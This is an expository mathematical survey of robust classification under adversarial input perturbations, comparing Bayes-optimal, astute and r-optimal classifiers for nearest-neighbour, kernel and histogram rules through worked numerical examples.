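# Competing targets for robust learning: r-optimal, astute and neighbourhood-preserving classifiers

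## Background: what a learning rule converges to

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, and a learning rule is a procedure that builds a classifier from labelled examples. Statisticians usually judge a learning rule by whether its error falls to the lowest that any classifier could have as the number of examples grows. For ordinary prediction, the classifier with the lowest error is called the Bayes classifier, and a well-developed theory covers which rules approach it. That theory assumes that inputs reach the classifier unaltered. If somebody may alter an input slightly, the Bayes classifier is no longer the obvious target, and researchers have proposed others. One is the r-optimal classifier, which maximizes the share of examples that it labels correctly and continues to label correctly under any change up to a fixed size r. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri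 (2021) proposed another, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes-optimal classifier, in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*. It keeps the full accuracy of the Bayes classifier and lets the size of the protected region around each input vary from place to place.

### Data, noise and the Bayes classifier

The standard setting has inputs x, labels y that are either +1 or −1, and a probability distribution that produces pairs (x, y) independently of one another. The learner gets n such pairs and doesn't know the distribution. Two things describe the distribution completely: how often each input turns up, and the function

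η(x) = the probability that an input x carries the label +1.

Where η(x) is 0 or 1, the input determines the label. Otherwise the label is partly random, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives two reasons for this. People may make mistakes when they label the data, for instance when sorting emails into spam and not spam, or the classes may overlap, so that the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. Their example of overlap is guessing a person's sex from their height: if someone 1.70 metres tall is male with probability 0.6, the best possible guess at that height is still wrong 40% of the time. Both cases enter the mathematics only through η, so "label noise" can refer to either.

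Anyone who knew η would have an easy job. Predicting +1 at x is right with probability η(x) and predicting −1 is right with probability 1 − η(x), so one picks whichever is larger. That is the Bayes classifier, g:

g(x) = +1 if η(x) ≥ 1/2, and −1 otherwise.

The error rate of g, called the Bayes error, is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over inputs drawn from the distribution. If η(x) = 0.9 everywhere, then g always outputs +1 and is wrong 10% of the time, and no classifier has a lower error rate.

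The Bayes classifier need not be unique, though. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (Pestov, 2025) states that a classifier reaches the Bayes error exactly when it outputs the majority label wherever η differs from 1/2, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. So either label is optimal at a tie (η = 1/2), and the formula above picks +1 by convention. Under a continuous distribution, the label at any single point can also change without affecting the error. Most importantly, so can the labels throughout any region where data never occur.

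Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, define the support, the region where data can occur, as the set of points x such that every ball around x has positive probability. In any space that matters in practice, a randomly drawn input lands in the support with probability one. A point outside the support has a ball around it with zero probability, and Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, note that its label must be chosen separately. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call the Bayes classifier undefined at such points.

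### An attacker who moves inputs

Ordinary theory can leave the classifier's behaviour in those regions unspecified because no test input lands there, but an attacker will move some inputs into them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, describe the usual threat as an adversary who knows everything about the trained classifier, including the training data and any parameters, but cannot interfere with training. The adversary can replace a test input x with any other input x′ within distance r of it. In their example, an autonomous car recognises a slightly defaced stop sign as a yield sign.

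The set of allowed replacements is the perturbation ball,

B(x, r) = all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r,

where d is whatever distance suits the application. Wang and colleagues use straight-line (Euclidean) distance; much other work on attacks uses the largest change to any single coordinate. In either case the true label is supposed to stay the same while the input moves, an assumption that gets harder to believe as r grows.

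A small example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, shows what the attacker gains from the blank regions. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Half of the data are positive and spread evenly between 0 and 0.25. The other half are negative and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. There is no label noise, and nothing ever falls in the gap. Take a classifier that outputs +1 below some threshold and −1 above it. Any threshold in the gap gives perfect accuracy, so all of these classifiers are Bayes classifiers. Now let the attacker move inputs by up to r = 0.1:

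| Threshold | Accuracy without attack | Inputs whose label the attacker can flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 20% (the positives above 0.15) |
| 0.375 | 100% | none |
| 0.5 | 100% | 10% (the negatives below 0.6) |

The middle threshold is plainly the one to want, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer it.

### Three rules that take a vote

Most of the theory about limits under attack concerns non-parametric rules, which don't fit a formula with a fixed number of parameters and instead let nearby training examples vote on the label of a new input. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri treat them all as weight functions. Given training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), such a rule assigns each example a weight wᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the sign of

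w₁(x)y₁ + w₂(x)y₂ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ.

The weights may depend on where the training inputs lie but not on their labels. (When the sum is exactly zero, the 2020 paper outputs −1 and the 2021 paper +1. Nothing much hangs on it.)

Three members of this family come up often. They differ on an example with three training points on a line, labelled −1 at 0.1, +1 at 0.4 and −1 at 0.5, and a new input at 0.3. The positive point is 0.1 from the new input, and the two negative points are each 0.2 from it.

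*k-nearest neighbours* (k-NN) gives weight 1/k to each of the k closest training examples and zero to the rest. With k = 3, the vote is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3, so the output is −1. With k = 1, only the closest example counts, and because it is positive, the output is +1.

*Kernel classifiers* take a weighted vote of all the examples. Each example's weight is proportional to K(d(x, xᵢ)/h), where K is a decreasing function called the kernel and h is a bandwidth that sets the distance scale. With K(t) = exp(−t²) and h = 0.1, the positive example has weight 0.368 before normalising and each negative example has weight 0.018. The normalised vote is about +0.82, so the output is +1, whereas 3-NN outputs −1 on the same data.

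*Histogram classifiers* divide the space into cells and take a majority vote inside each cell. In the version that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri analyse, the rule starts with one cube around all the training data and repeatedly splits any cube that holds more than a set number of examples into smaller cubes with sides half as long. Suppose the limit is one example per cell and the starting cube runs from 0 to 1. The final cells are 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 1. The new input at 0.3 falls in a cell whose only training example is the positive one, so the output is +1. A cell with no examples gets −1 by default.

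Kernel classifiers in this sense differ from kernel machines, such as support vector machines. Both add up kernel terms, but training a kernel machine uses the labels to set a coefficient for each example. Kernel machines are therefore not weight functions, and the results for kernel votes don't automatically apply to them. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, attacked kernel machines on image and tabular data and found that their accuracy fell more gradually than that of neural networks with standard training.

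### Consistency

A learning rule is consistent if its accuracy approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the training set grows. That is, for any small ε and δ there is a sample size N such that, with N or more training examples, the rule produces a classifier whose accuracy is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. If this holds for every distribution, the rule is universally consistent.

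For a long time nobody knew whether any universally consistent rule existed. The statistician Charles Stone settled the matter in 1977, and as von Luxburg and Schölkopf recount, the rule in the proof was k-NN. It has to use more neighbours as the data grow, in such a way that

k → ∞ and k/n → 0.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call the two halves of this condition "precision" and "locality". An average of k noisy labels fluctuates by roughly 1/√k, so k has to grow for the average to settle on the correct sign. The k nearest neighbours fill a ball that holds about k/n of the probability, so k/n has to shrink to keep the vote from including examples too far away to be relevant. Taking k = √n satisfies both requirements. With 10,000 examples, each vote then averages 100 labels from the nearest 1% of the data.

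What goes wrong if k stays fixed? von Luxburg and Schölkopf work this out for η(x) = 0.9 everywhere, where the Bayes error is 0.10. The 1-NN classifier copies the label of the closest example, which is −1 a tenth of the time. It errs when exactly one of the two labels, the copied one and the true one, is −1, and that happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, no matter how many examples there are. With k = 3, two of the three neighbours have to be negative for a bad vote, which has probability 0.028, and the error drops to about 0.122. It gets closer to 0.10 with every increase in k but never arrives while k is fixed. In general the 1-NN error tends to the average of 2η(x)(1 − η(x)) under mild conditions, a result of Cover and Hart that Chaudhuri and Dasgupta restate. (Wang and colleagues quote a version of this formula as a limit for accuracy, which is a slip: it is an error rate.)

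At the other extreme, when k = n, every input gets the majority label of the training set, so the classifier is constant.

The other two rules need the same balance. For kernel classifiers in d dimensions, the usual requirements are that h shrinks to zero while nhᵈ grows without limit, so that the window narrows but still contains more and more examples. For histograms, the number of examples a cell may hold before it splits must grow, but more slowly than n.

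Pestov notes that 1-NN is consistent when the labels carry no noise, as the formula 2η(1 − η) suggests, and that the guarantee for k-NN depends on the distance. The guarantee holds in ordinary Euclidean space, but even on the real line, k-NN fails for some distributions under a distance closely related to the usual one.

### What accuracy leaves open

In the example with the gap, 1-NN and the histogram rule are both consistent. The 1-NN boundary lies halfway between the rightmost positive example and the leftmost negative one, so it converges to 0.375, where an attacker with reach 0.1 cannot change any predictions. The histogram rule eventually creates a cell from 0.25 to 0.5, which never receives any data and so outputs −1 by default. Its boundary then stays at 0.25 however much data is added, and the attacker can change the prediction on a fifth of all inputs.

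Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri found the same split in a simulation on two interleaved, noise-free half-moons, again with r = 0.1. As the training set grew, astuteness, the share of test points that the classifier labelled correctly and an attacker couldn't flip, went to 1 for 1-NN and to about 0.5 for the histogram rule. They suspect the histogram's cells keep shrinking, so that more and more positive points have an empty cell within the attacker's reach.

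Consistent rules can also fail inside the support, so a sensible default label for the empty space is not enough to make them robust. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) show this in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, which studies rules that interpolate, meaning that the classifier reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. One such rule is a nearest-neighbour vote in which an example's weight goes to infinity as the new input approaches it. This rule is consistent, but it gives the wrong label in a small patch around each mislabelled training example. The total probability of these patches goes to zero as the training set grows, so a random test input will almost never land in one and accuracy doesn't suffer. But if there is some label noise everywhere, the patches end up arbitrarily close to every point in the support, and an attacker can reach one with a very small change to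 the input.

Plain k-NN with fixed k has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues prove that wherever η varies continuously and lies strictly between 0 and 1, the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted label shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, put the general point into an inequality. Take any classifier, and ask by how much its error under attack exceeds the Bayes error. Call that the excess under attack. Then

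½(E + B) ≤ excess under attack ≤ E + B,

where E is the classifier's ordinary excess error, with no attack, and B is the probability that an input lies within r of a point that the classifier labels differently. For the histogram rule in the gap example E tends to 0 and B to 0.2. For the interpolating rule E also tends to 0, while B approaches 1. Consistency is a statement about E alone.

A small B is not enough by itself, since a constant classifier has B = 0 but is wrong on half of the data in the gap example. A rule also cannot always drive both terms to zero. If η crosses 1/2 where the data is dense, every accurate classifier has to change its label there, so some inputs will be within the attacker's reach even if the distribution is known perfectly. Two rules can both converge to the Bayes classifier's accuracy and still differ greatly in robustness, so a robust rule needs a more exact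 target than accuracy provides.

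## Astuteness: scoring accuracy and robustness together

The usual score for a classifier under attack starts from a distance. Wang and colleagues define the robustness radius of a classifier f at an input x as the distance from x to the nearest input that f labels differently:

ρ(f, x) = inf { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

If ρ(f, x) = 0.3, no attack that changes x by less than 0.3 can alter the predicted label. In the earlier example with a gap, the threshold at 0.375 has a robustness radius of at least 0.125 at every input that can occur.

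The radius doesn't depend on whether the label is right, so it is useless as a goal by itself. A constant classifier gives every input the same label, so its radius is infinite everywhere. On the line or in the plane, only constant classifiers have a radius that stays above some positive minimum everywhere, because any classifier that uses both labels has a boundary, and inputs right next to the boundary have radii close to zero.

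Wang and colleagues therefore look only at inputs drawn from the distribution, and measure robustness at radius r as the probability that ρ(f, x) ≥ r. This is a fairer measure for the threshold at 0.375, whose boundary lies where no inputs occur, but the constant classifier still scores 1, as would a spam filter that lets every email through.

### Correct and unchanged within r

Astuteness adds the missing requirement. For a classifier f and a radius r, it is the probability, over a random labelled example (x, y), that the classifier is correct and has a large enough robustness radius:

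A_r(f) = Pr( f(x) = y and ρ(f, x) ≥ r ).

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri write the same idea as f(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball B(x, r). The two versions can disagree only when the nearest differently labelled input lies at distance exactly r. Astuteness equals ordinary accuracy at r = 0 and never increases as r grows. A constant classifier's astuteness equals its accuracy at every radius. Much of the literature uses one minus astuteness, called adversarial risk or robust risk.

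Astuteness is a score that depends on the classifier, the distribution and the radius. Like accuracy, it does not by itself define a target for a learning rule to converge to. One must also specify which classifier, or which value of the score, the rule should approach.

For calculations, a formula from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, is handy. Let S₊ be the inputs where f outputs +1 with robustness radius at least r, and S₋ the inputs where it outputs −1 with robustness radius at least r. Then, with the averages taken over the distribution of inputs,

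A_r(f) = average of η(x) over S₊ + average of 1 − η(x) over S₋,

where inputs outside the named set count as zero. So each robust input contributes the probability of its predicted label, and every other input contributes nothing.

Take inputs spread uniformly over [0, 1] with η(x) = x, so that an input at 0.7 is positive 70% of the time. The Bayes classifier outputs +1 from 1/2 upwards and −1 below. Its accuracy is the integral of x from 1/2 to 1 plus the integral of 1 − x from 0 to 1/2. Each is 3/8, which gives 3/4. Under an attack of size r (up to 1/2), only inputs above 1/2 + r or below 1/2 − r are robust, so the integrals shrink to

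A_r = 2 × ½ × (1 − (1/2 + r)²) = 1 − (1/2 + r)².

At r = 0.1, astuteness is 0.64. The attacker can flip the prediction on a 0.2 fraction of inputs, those between 0.4 and 0.6, but astuteness is only 0.11 below the accuracy of 0.75 because the classifier was already wrong on the other 0.09. Zhang and colleagues recall a general identity from earlier work, in which the risk under attack equals the ordinary error plus the probability of a correct answer that the attacker can change. Here that is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36.

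A correct answer with a radius just under r therefore counts the same as a wrong one. At r ≈ 0.207, the threshold classifier and a constant classifier both have an astuteness of 0.5, although without an attack the threshold classifier is right 75% of the time and the constant classifier 50%. Anyone who expects attacks to be rare would surely prefer the threshold classifier. A correct answer with a radius of 10r also counts the same as one with a radius of r.

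One way around this is to report two numbers. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, keep the classification error separate from the "boundary volume", the share of inputs whose predicted label an attacker can flip (B in the earlier inequality). For Gaussian inputs, their algorithm is guaranteed to compete in error with the best classifier whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r, and to keep its own boundary volume within a constant factor of Kr. The sum of the two numbers is again an upper bound on the robust risk, though not a tight one, because it counts twice any input that is both misclassified and flippable. In the uniform example at r = 0.1, the sum is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, while the true robust risk is 0.36.

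Astuteness is also harder to measure than accuracy, for which a labelled test set is enough. If an attack on a test input fails, a better attack might still succeed, so attacks give only an upper estimate of astuteness. A lower estimate needs a proof, for each input, that the classifier gives the same label to every point within r of it. Wang and colleagues use only standard attacks in their experiments.

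For 1-NN, Yang and colleagues can compute the robustness radius exactly. The space splits into one convex cell per training example, with a constant label in each, so they find the closest point to the input in every cell with a different label and take the distance to the nearest of these points. With k neighbours the number of regions grows like nᵏ, so for larger k they search only some of the regions near the input.

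### Observed labels or Bayes labels

The December 2017 version of the paper by Wang and colleagues used a different score, R-accuracy. It also requires a robustness radius of at least r, but it compares the prediction with the Bayes label g(x) instead of the observed label y:

R-accuracy = Pr( f(x) = g(x) and ρ(f, x) ≥ r ).

Without label noise, y and g(x) agree, so the two scores are identical. With noise, the scores can differ because a robust input adds 1 or 0 to R-accuracy but η(x) or 1 − η(x) to astuteness. For example, if η(x) = 0.9 everywhere, the constant classifier +1 has an R-accuracy of 1 at every radius and an astuteness of 0.9.

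One might think this only shifts the scale, but it can change which classifier wins. In the uniform example:

| Attack size r | Threshold at 1/2, R-accuracy | Threshold at 1/2, astuteness | Constant +1, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

At r = 0.22 the threshold has higher R-accuracy than the constant but lower astuteness. The constant disagrees with the Bayes classifier on every input below 1/2, so none of those inputs count toward its R-accuracy. But a quarter of them are labelled +1, as the constant predicts, and these count toward its astuteness.

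R-accuracy separates two obstacles that astuteness combines: the distance robustness requires between differently labeled points, and label noise. If a classifier is robust at two points and labels them differently, the balls of radius r around them cannot overlap, so the points must be at least about 2r apart. Wang and colleagues use this to show that the R-accuracy of any classifier is at most the probability of the largest set of inputs in which points with different Bayes labels lie more than 2r apart. In the uniform example at r = 0.1, forming such a set requires removing a strip of width 0.2, so the upper bound is 0.8, which the threshold at 1/2 reaches. Label noise alone accounts for the further drop in astuteness from 0.80 to 0.64.

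On real data the noise may matter a good deal. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) estimates a ceiling on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Certified robust accuracy is the share of examples on which a classifier is provably right and stays right, so it gives a lower estimate of astuteness. The estimated ceiling is 67.49%, while the best methods improved from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The ceiling depends on how much the classes overlap, which nobody knows exactly for photographs, so the estimate is probably less precise than its decimals suggest.

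Astuteness is also more practical than r-accuracy because it needs only the labels that come with the data. R-accuracy needs the Bayes label of every test input, which is rarely available outside simulations. The July 2018 version of the paper defines astuteness as its main score.

### When the true label moves as well

Astuteness and R-accuracy both assume that x′ has the same correct label as x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out that researchers have compared the prediction at x′ with three different things: the prediction at x, the true label of x, and the true label of x′. Astuteness uses the true label of x. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the true label is positive exactly when x ≥ 1/2. A classifier with its threshold at 1/2 classifies every point correctly, including every x′, but its astuteness at r = 0.1 is 0.8.

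The mismatch can also make a classifier look better than it is. Diochnos and colleagues study strings of random bits, where the true label is positive if certain bits are all 1. Suppose three bits matter, but a learner has wrongly concluded that these three and seventeen others must all be 1. This classifier almost always answers "negative", and is wrong on about an eighth of the inputs. An attacker who can flip three bits can hardly ever change its answer, so its astuteness is about 87%. But three flips are enough to turn nearly any string into a truly positive one, which the classifier then gets wrong.

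Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, define adversarial risk so that a change counts as an attack only if a reference classifier, such as a human viewer, gives x and x′ the same label. When the reference is the Bayes classifier, they prove that any classifier minimising ordinary error plus a multiple of this adversarial risk is itself a Bayes classifier, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If the observed label is instead treated as correct throughout the ball, as in astuteness, their guarantee needs a margin condition, which is that the Bayes label must not change within the attacker's reach of any input, except with probability zero. The uniform example violates this condition for every r > 0.

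The right definition depends on the attack. A few stickers don't turn a stop sign into a yield sign, so the label of x is still the correct answer. But if r is large enough to turn a handwritten 1 into a real 7, astuteness penalises a classifier for reading the 7 correctly.

### Robust where the Bayes classifier is robust

The earliest proposed target still uses the Bayes classifier as the standard. Wang and colleagues require a learning rule, given enough data, to become robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust. In the uniform example with r = 0.1, a classifier meets this target if its prediction stays the same within distance 0.1 of each input below 0.4 or above 0.6. The target doesn't require robustness at inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, because the Bayes classifier isn't robust there.

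Wang and colleagues show that k-NN reaches this target if k grows fast enough, at least on the order of √(dn log n) in d dimensions. With 10,000 examples in two dimensions, that is about 430 neighbours, ignoring constant factors, while k = √n = 100 is enough for accuracy. Robustness needs more neighbours because the attacker can move the input anywhere in the ball, so the vote must be right at every point of it rather than only at a typical input. They consider such values of k too large to use in practice, which led them to a pruned version of 1-NN, and they leave open whether k has to be that large.

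As a target this has an obvious appeal. It asks for nothing that the Bayes classifier doesn't already deliver, so it never conflicts with accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri object that the Bayes classifier may be a poor model of robustness, and they give an example in which it is about as poor as possible. Inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and

η(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) sin(4πx/r).

(The formula printed in their paper lacks the factor 1/2 in front of the sine, so it gives probabilities as high as 3/2. Halving the wave fixes this and leaves the argument intact.)

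The wave repeats every r/2. With r = 0.1, the Bayes label switches every 0.025, so an attacker who can move an input by 0.1 can always reach both labels. The Bayes classifier is right about 82% of the time without an attack, but its astuteness is 0. The constant classifier +1 is right half the time, and no attacker can change that, so its astuteness is 1/2. Their R-accuracy scores are also 0 and 1/2. Because the Bayes classifier is robust nowhere, every classifier meets the target, including those with zero astuteness.

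This example is contrived, but the argument does not need its rapid oscillation. In the uniform example, η rises in a straight line and crosses 1/2 once, and the constant classifier is still more astute than the Bayes classifier once r exceeds 0.207. The comparison depends on how far the attacker can reach relative to the size of the regions where the Bayes label stays the same.

The objection is much weaker for small r and well-behaved distributions. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk, which is the one with the highest astuteness. They assume that inputs can occur everywhere and that the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Under these assumptions, within any bounded region,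 every input that this classifier labels positive lies within a constant times √r of one that the Bayes classifier labels positive, and vice versa. If the boundary is smooth, the bound improves to a constant times r. However, the constants depend on the distribution, and in the oscillating example the distribution changes with r so that the waves are always narrow relative to the attacker's reach.

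The objection therefore holds whenever r is not small compared with the regions where the Bayes label is constant, and in applications the attacker sets r rather than the statistician. Yang and colleagues, and later Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, drop the Bayes classifier as the target and aim instead for the highest astuteness that any classifier can have at radius r.

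## The r-optimal classifier

To maximize ordinary accuracy, one can pick the best label at each input separately. This doesn't work for astuteness, because changing the label at one point affects the robustness of every input within r of it. Yang and colleagues therefore choose the robust inputs first and then the classifier.

With two labels, the method starts from two sets of inputs: P, where the classifier will robustly output +1, and N, where it will robustly output −1. Their score is

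score(P, N) = average of η(x) over P + average of 1 − η(x) over N,

where inputs outside the named set count as zero, as before. The one constraint is that every point of P lies at least 2r from every point of N. After finding the pair with the highest score, extend both sets by r: output +1 at every point within r of P, −1 at every point within r of N, and either label anywhere else. Any classifier built this way is an r-optimal classifier. With more than two labels there is one set per label, and every two sets must be 2r apart.

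At r = 0 the constraint only stops the sets from overlapping, so the best choice puts each input in the set of its more likely label, which gives the Bayes classifier. For larger r, a strip of width 2r must separate the sets, and inputs in the strip add nothing to the score even if the classifier labels them correctly. The best pair puts the strip where it lowers the score least. On a finite training set, the same optimisation becomes adversarial pruning, which deletes the fewest examples needed to leave the rest r-separated.

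### Why no classifier does better

Let f be any classifier, and suppose it robustly outputs +1 at u and −1 at v. If u and v were less than 2r apart, their midpoint would be within r of both, so f would have to label it both +1 and −1. So u and v are at least 2r apart, and the robust sets of f satisfy the constraint on P and N. By the formula from the previous section, the astuteness of f equals the score of its robust sets, so it can't exceed the highest score of any permitted pair.

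The constructed classifier reaches that maximum. It outputs +1 all around each point of P, out to distance r, so it is robust there, and the same goes for N. Its astuteness is therefore at least score(P, N), and by the first half of the argument it can't be more. (Yang and colleagues write that its robust sets are exactly P and N. They can be larger, but only by inputs that add nothing to the score.)

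The proof needs a straight line between u and v, which not every input space has. Suppose all features are 0 or 1 and distance means the largest change in any feature. Any two different inputs are then exactly 1 apart. An attacker with r = 0.9 can't change the input, so the Bayes classifier is as astute as it is accurate. But P and N would have to be 1.8 apart, which is impossible unless one of them is empty, so the optimisation returns a constant classifier. Yang and colleagues work in spaces where the line exists. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri restate the optimisation for general metric spaces, where it can fail in this way. They also give a safer definition of the r-optimal classifier, as any classifier with the highest astuteness at radius r.

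### Sets exactly 2r apart

The two papers also differ on ties. Yang and colleagues require P and N to be at least 2r apart, so a point halfway between them can lie exactly r from both, and their definition assigns it both labels. Either label is acceptable, because they don't count a differently labelled point at exactly r as reducing an input's robustness.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri let the attacker move an input by the full distance r, so they require P and N to be more than 2r apart. This removes the conflict at the halfway point, but the optimisation may then have no solution. In the uniform example, where η(x) = x on [0, 1], narrowing the strip between P and N towards 2r always raises the score, but a width of exactly 2r is forbidden. The problem disappears if the requirement applies only to individual pairs of points, one from P and one from N. P can then include its endpoint 1/2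 + r as long as N leaves out 1/2 − r.

If the inputs have a probability density, the choice between the "at least" and "more than" conventions doesn't affect astuteness, because the inputs at distance exactly r from a given set have probability zero. With point masses, the choice can matter a lot. For example, suppose half of the data is at 0 with label −1 and the other half is at 2r with label +1. Under the "at least" convention, a threshold at r has astuteness 1. Under the "more than" convention, the attacker can move both inputs to r, so no classifier has astuteness above 1/2.

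Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give a version with three equally likely classes, each at a single point, with any two points exactly 2r apart. The attacker can move all three to the same place, so the best possible astuteness is 1/3. If one point is even slightly farther from the other two, the attacker can no longer move it to the same place as either of them, and the best astuteness rises to 2/3. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri note that when classes are exactly 2r apart, a rule may be unable to find the exact robust boundary from a finite sample, so they allow an r-consistent rule an arbitrarily small loss of radius.

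### Whether a best classifier exists

Theorists who work with adversarial risk call a classifier that minimises it an adversarial Bayes classifier. This is the same as the r-optimal classifier, though they usually write the radius as ε instead of r. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) make this connection in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*. They point out that both papers on the r-optimal classifier tacitly assume that it exists, although the papers' results don't depend on this assumption.

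It isn't obvious that an r-optimal classifier exists, since a supremum need not be attained, as the optimisation with "more than 2r" showed. Awasthi and colleagues prove that one does for attacks measured in any norm, provided that the positive or the negative examples have a density. They take a sequence of classifiers whose adversarial risk approaches the lowest possible value. They then extract a subsequence for which the region that the attacker can push into the +1 side converges, apart from a set of probability zero, and show that the limiting classifier attains the minimum. Their original 2021 version left out the density condition, and the extended version corrects this. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, cites a later theorem that gives existence without the condition.

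Awasthi and colleagues also prove that there is always an r-optimal classifier in which every point labelled +1 lies in some ball of radius r that is labelled +1 throughout, though not necessarily at its centre. So +1 regions too thin to hold such a ball are never necessary for r-optimality. No input in such a region is robust, and the region only gives the attacker somewhere to push negative examples. The same is true of −1, though possibly for a different r-optimal classifier.

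With more than two classes, randomising can help. Put three equally likely classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9r. A classifier that gives each point a single label can protect only one corner, so its astuteness is at most 1/3. No point lies within r of all three corners, so a classifier that picks at random between the two labels wherever two corners are within r is right at least half the time, whatever the attacker does. Existence results for many classes, such as the one that Kim and Kwon use, therefore allow probabilistic classifiers. They note that with two classes, some classifier that gives each point a single label is always among the best.

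### Classes that are far apart

The easy case is an r-separated distribution. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a distribution r-separated if there are two sets, one containing all the positive examples and the other all the negative ones (except with probability zero), such that every point of one is more than 2r from every point of the other. Such a distribution has no label noise, because no input can belong to both sets.

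On an r-separated distribution, the set P containing the positive examples and the set N containing the negative ones solve the optimisation, because they satisfy the constraint and capture all of the probability. The r-optimal classifier therefore has astuteness 1. Its accuracy is then also 1, so it is also a Bayes classifier. Conversely, in Euclidean space, if some classifier has astuteness 1 against an attacker who can move inputs by exactly r, the distribution must be r-separated.

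In the earlier example with a gap, positives lay between 0 and 0.25 and negatives between 0.5 and 1. These classes are r-separated for r = 0.1, since the gap of 0.25 is more than 2r = 0.2. An r-optimal classifier must output +1 up to 0.35 and −1 from 0.4 onwards. Between those points it can output either label, because the attacker can't move an input there.

### The uniform example and the jump at 0.207

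When the classes overlap, astuteness 1 is out of reach and the optimisation has to give something up. In the uniform example, the density of positive examples at x is x and that of negative examples is 1 − x. Suppose the classifier outputs −1 to the left of a boundary a and +1 to its right. Moving the boundary slightly to the right makes some negative examples near a − r robust and some positive examples near a + r vulnerable. At the best position the gain and the loss cancel:

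density of positives at a + r = density of negatives at a − r.

Here that means a + r = 1 − (a − r), which gives a = 1/2 for every r.

Frank proves that, when data on the line have a density, one only needs to compare classifiers made of intervals longer than 2r to find out whether several boundaries would do better than one. Wherever the densities are continuous, each boundary must satisfy the balance condition above, or its mirror image if the labels change from +1 to −1. In the uniform example, a boundary from +1 to −1 at 1/2 satisfies the mirror-image condition, but 1/2 is the worst position for such a boundary. The remaining candidates are the threshold from −1 to +1 at 1/2 and the two constant classifiers.

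The threshold's astuteness, 1 − (1/2 + r)², falls to the constants' 1/2 at r = (√2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.207.

| Attack size r | r-optimal classifier | Its astuteness | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Threshold at 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | Threshold at 1/2 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | Threshold at 1/2 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.21 | Either constant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | Either constant | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As r grows, the best astuteness declines smoothly and then levels off, but accuracy drops abruptly from 3/4 to 1/2 when the optimal classifier switches from the threshold to the constant. At r = 0.21, just past the switch, the threshold has an astuteness of 0.496, so the constant gains less than half a percentage point of astuteness and loses 25 points of accuracy. Astuteness does not reflect that loss. The three-cluster example in Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's 2021 paper leads to the same kind of loss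 without label noise.

Zhang and colleagues describe the choice behind the jump in general terms. When η is above 1/2 in one part of a stretch of inputs and below 1/2 in another, a classifier can use one label throughout and lose accuracy where the other label is more likely. Or it can keep both labels, which lets the attacker change the predictions in a strip whose width is proportional to r. The unavoidable loss of accuracy is, up to a constant factor, the smaller of these two losses. As r grows, it therefore becomes better to give up the separate labels of small regions before those of large ones.

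In the uniform example the best astuteness is 3/4 − r − r² before the jump, so for small r it falls short of the Bayes accuracy by roughly r. Zhang and colleagues show that this gap can be considerably larger. Suppose η changes at most in proportion to distance, but the share of inputs with η within t of 1/2 can be as large as a multiple of √t. In the worst case the gap is then of order r^(3/4), which at r = 0.01 is about 0.03 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. Their worst-case distributions have many small regions, each about √r wide, so that erasing a region reduces astuteness about as much as keeping it.

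### When the r-optimal classifier is unique

Past r = 0.207, the two constant classifiers tie for the best score, although they disagree on every input. Approaching "the" r-optimal classifier therefore has no definite meaning there, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define r-consistency in terms of the best score rather than a particular classifier.

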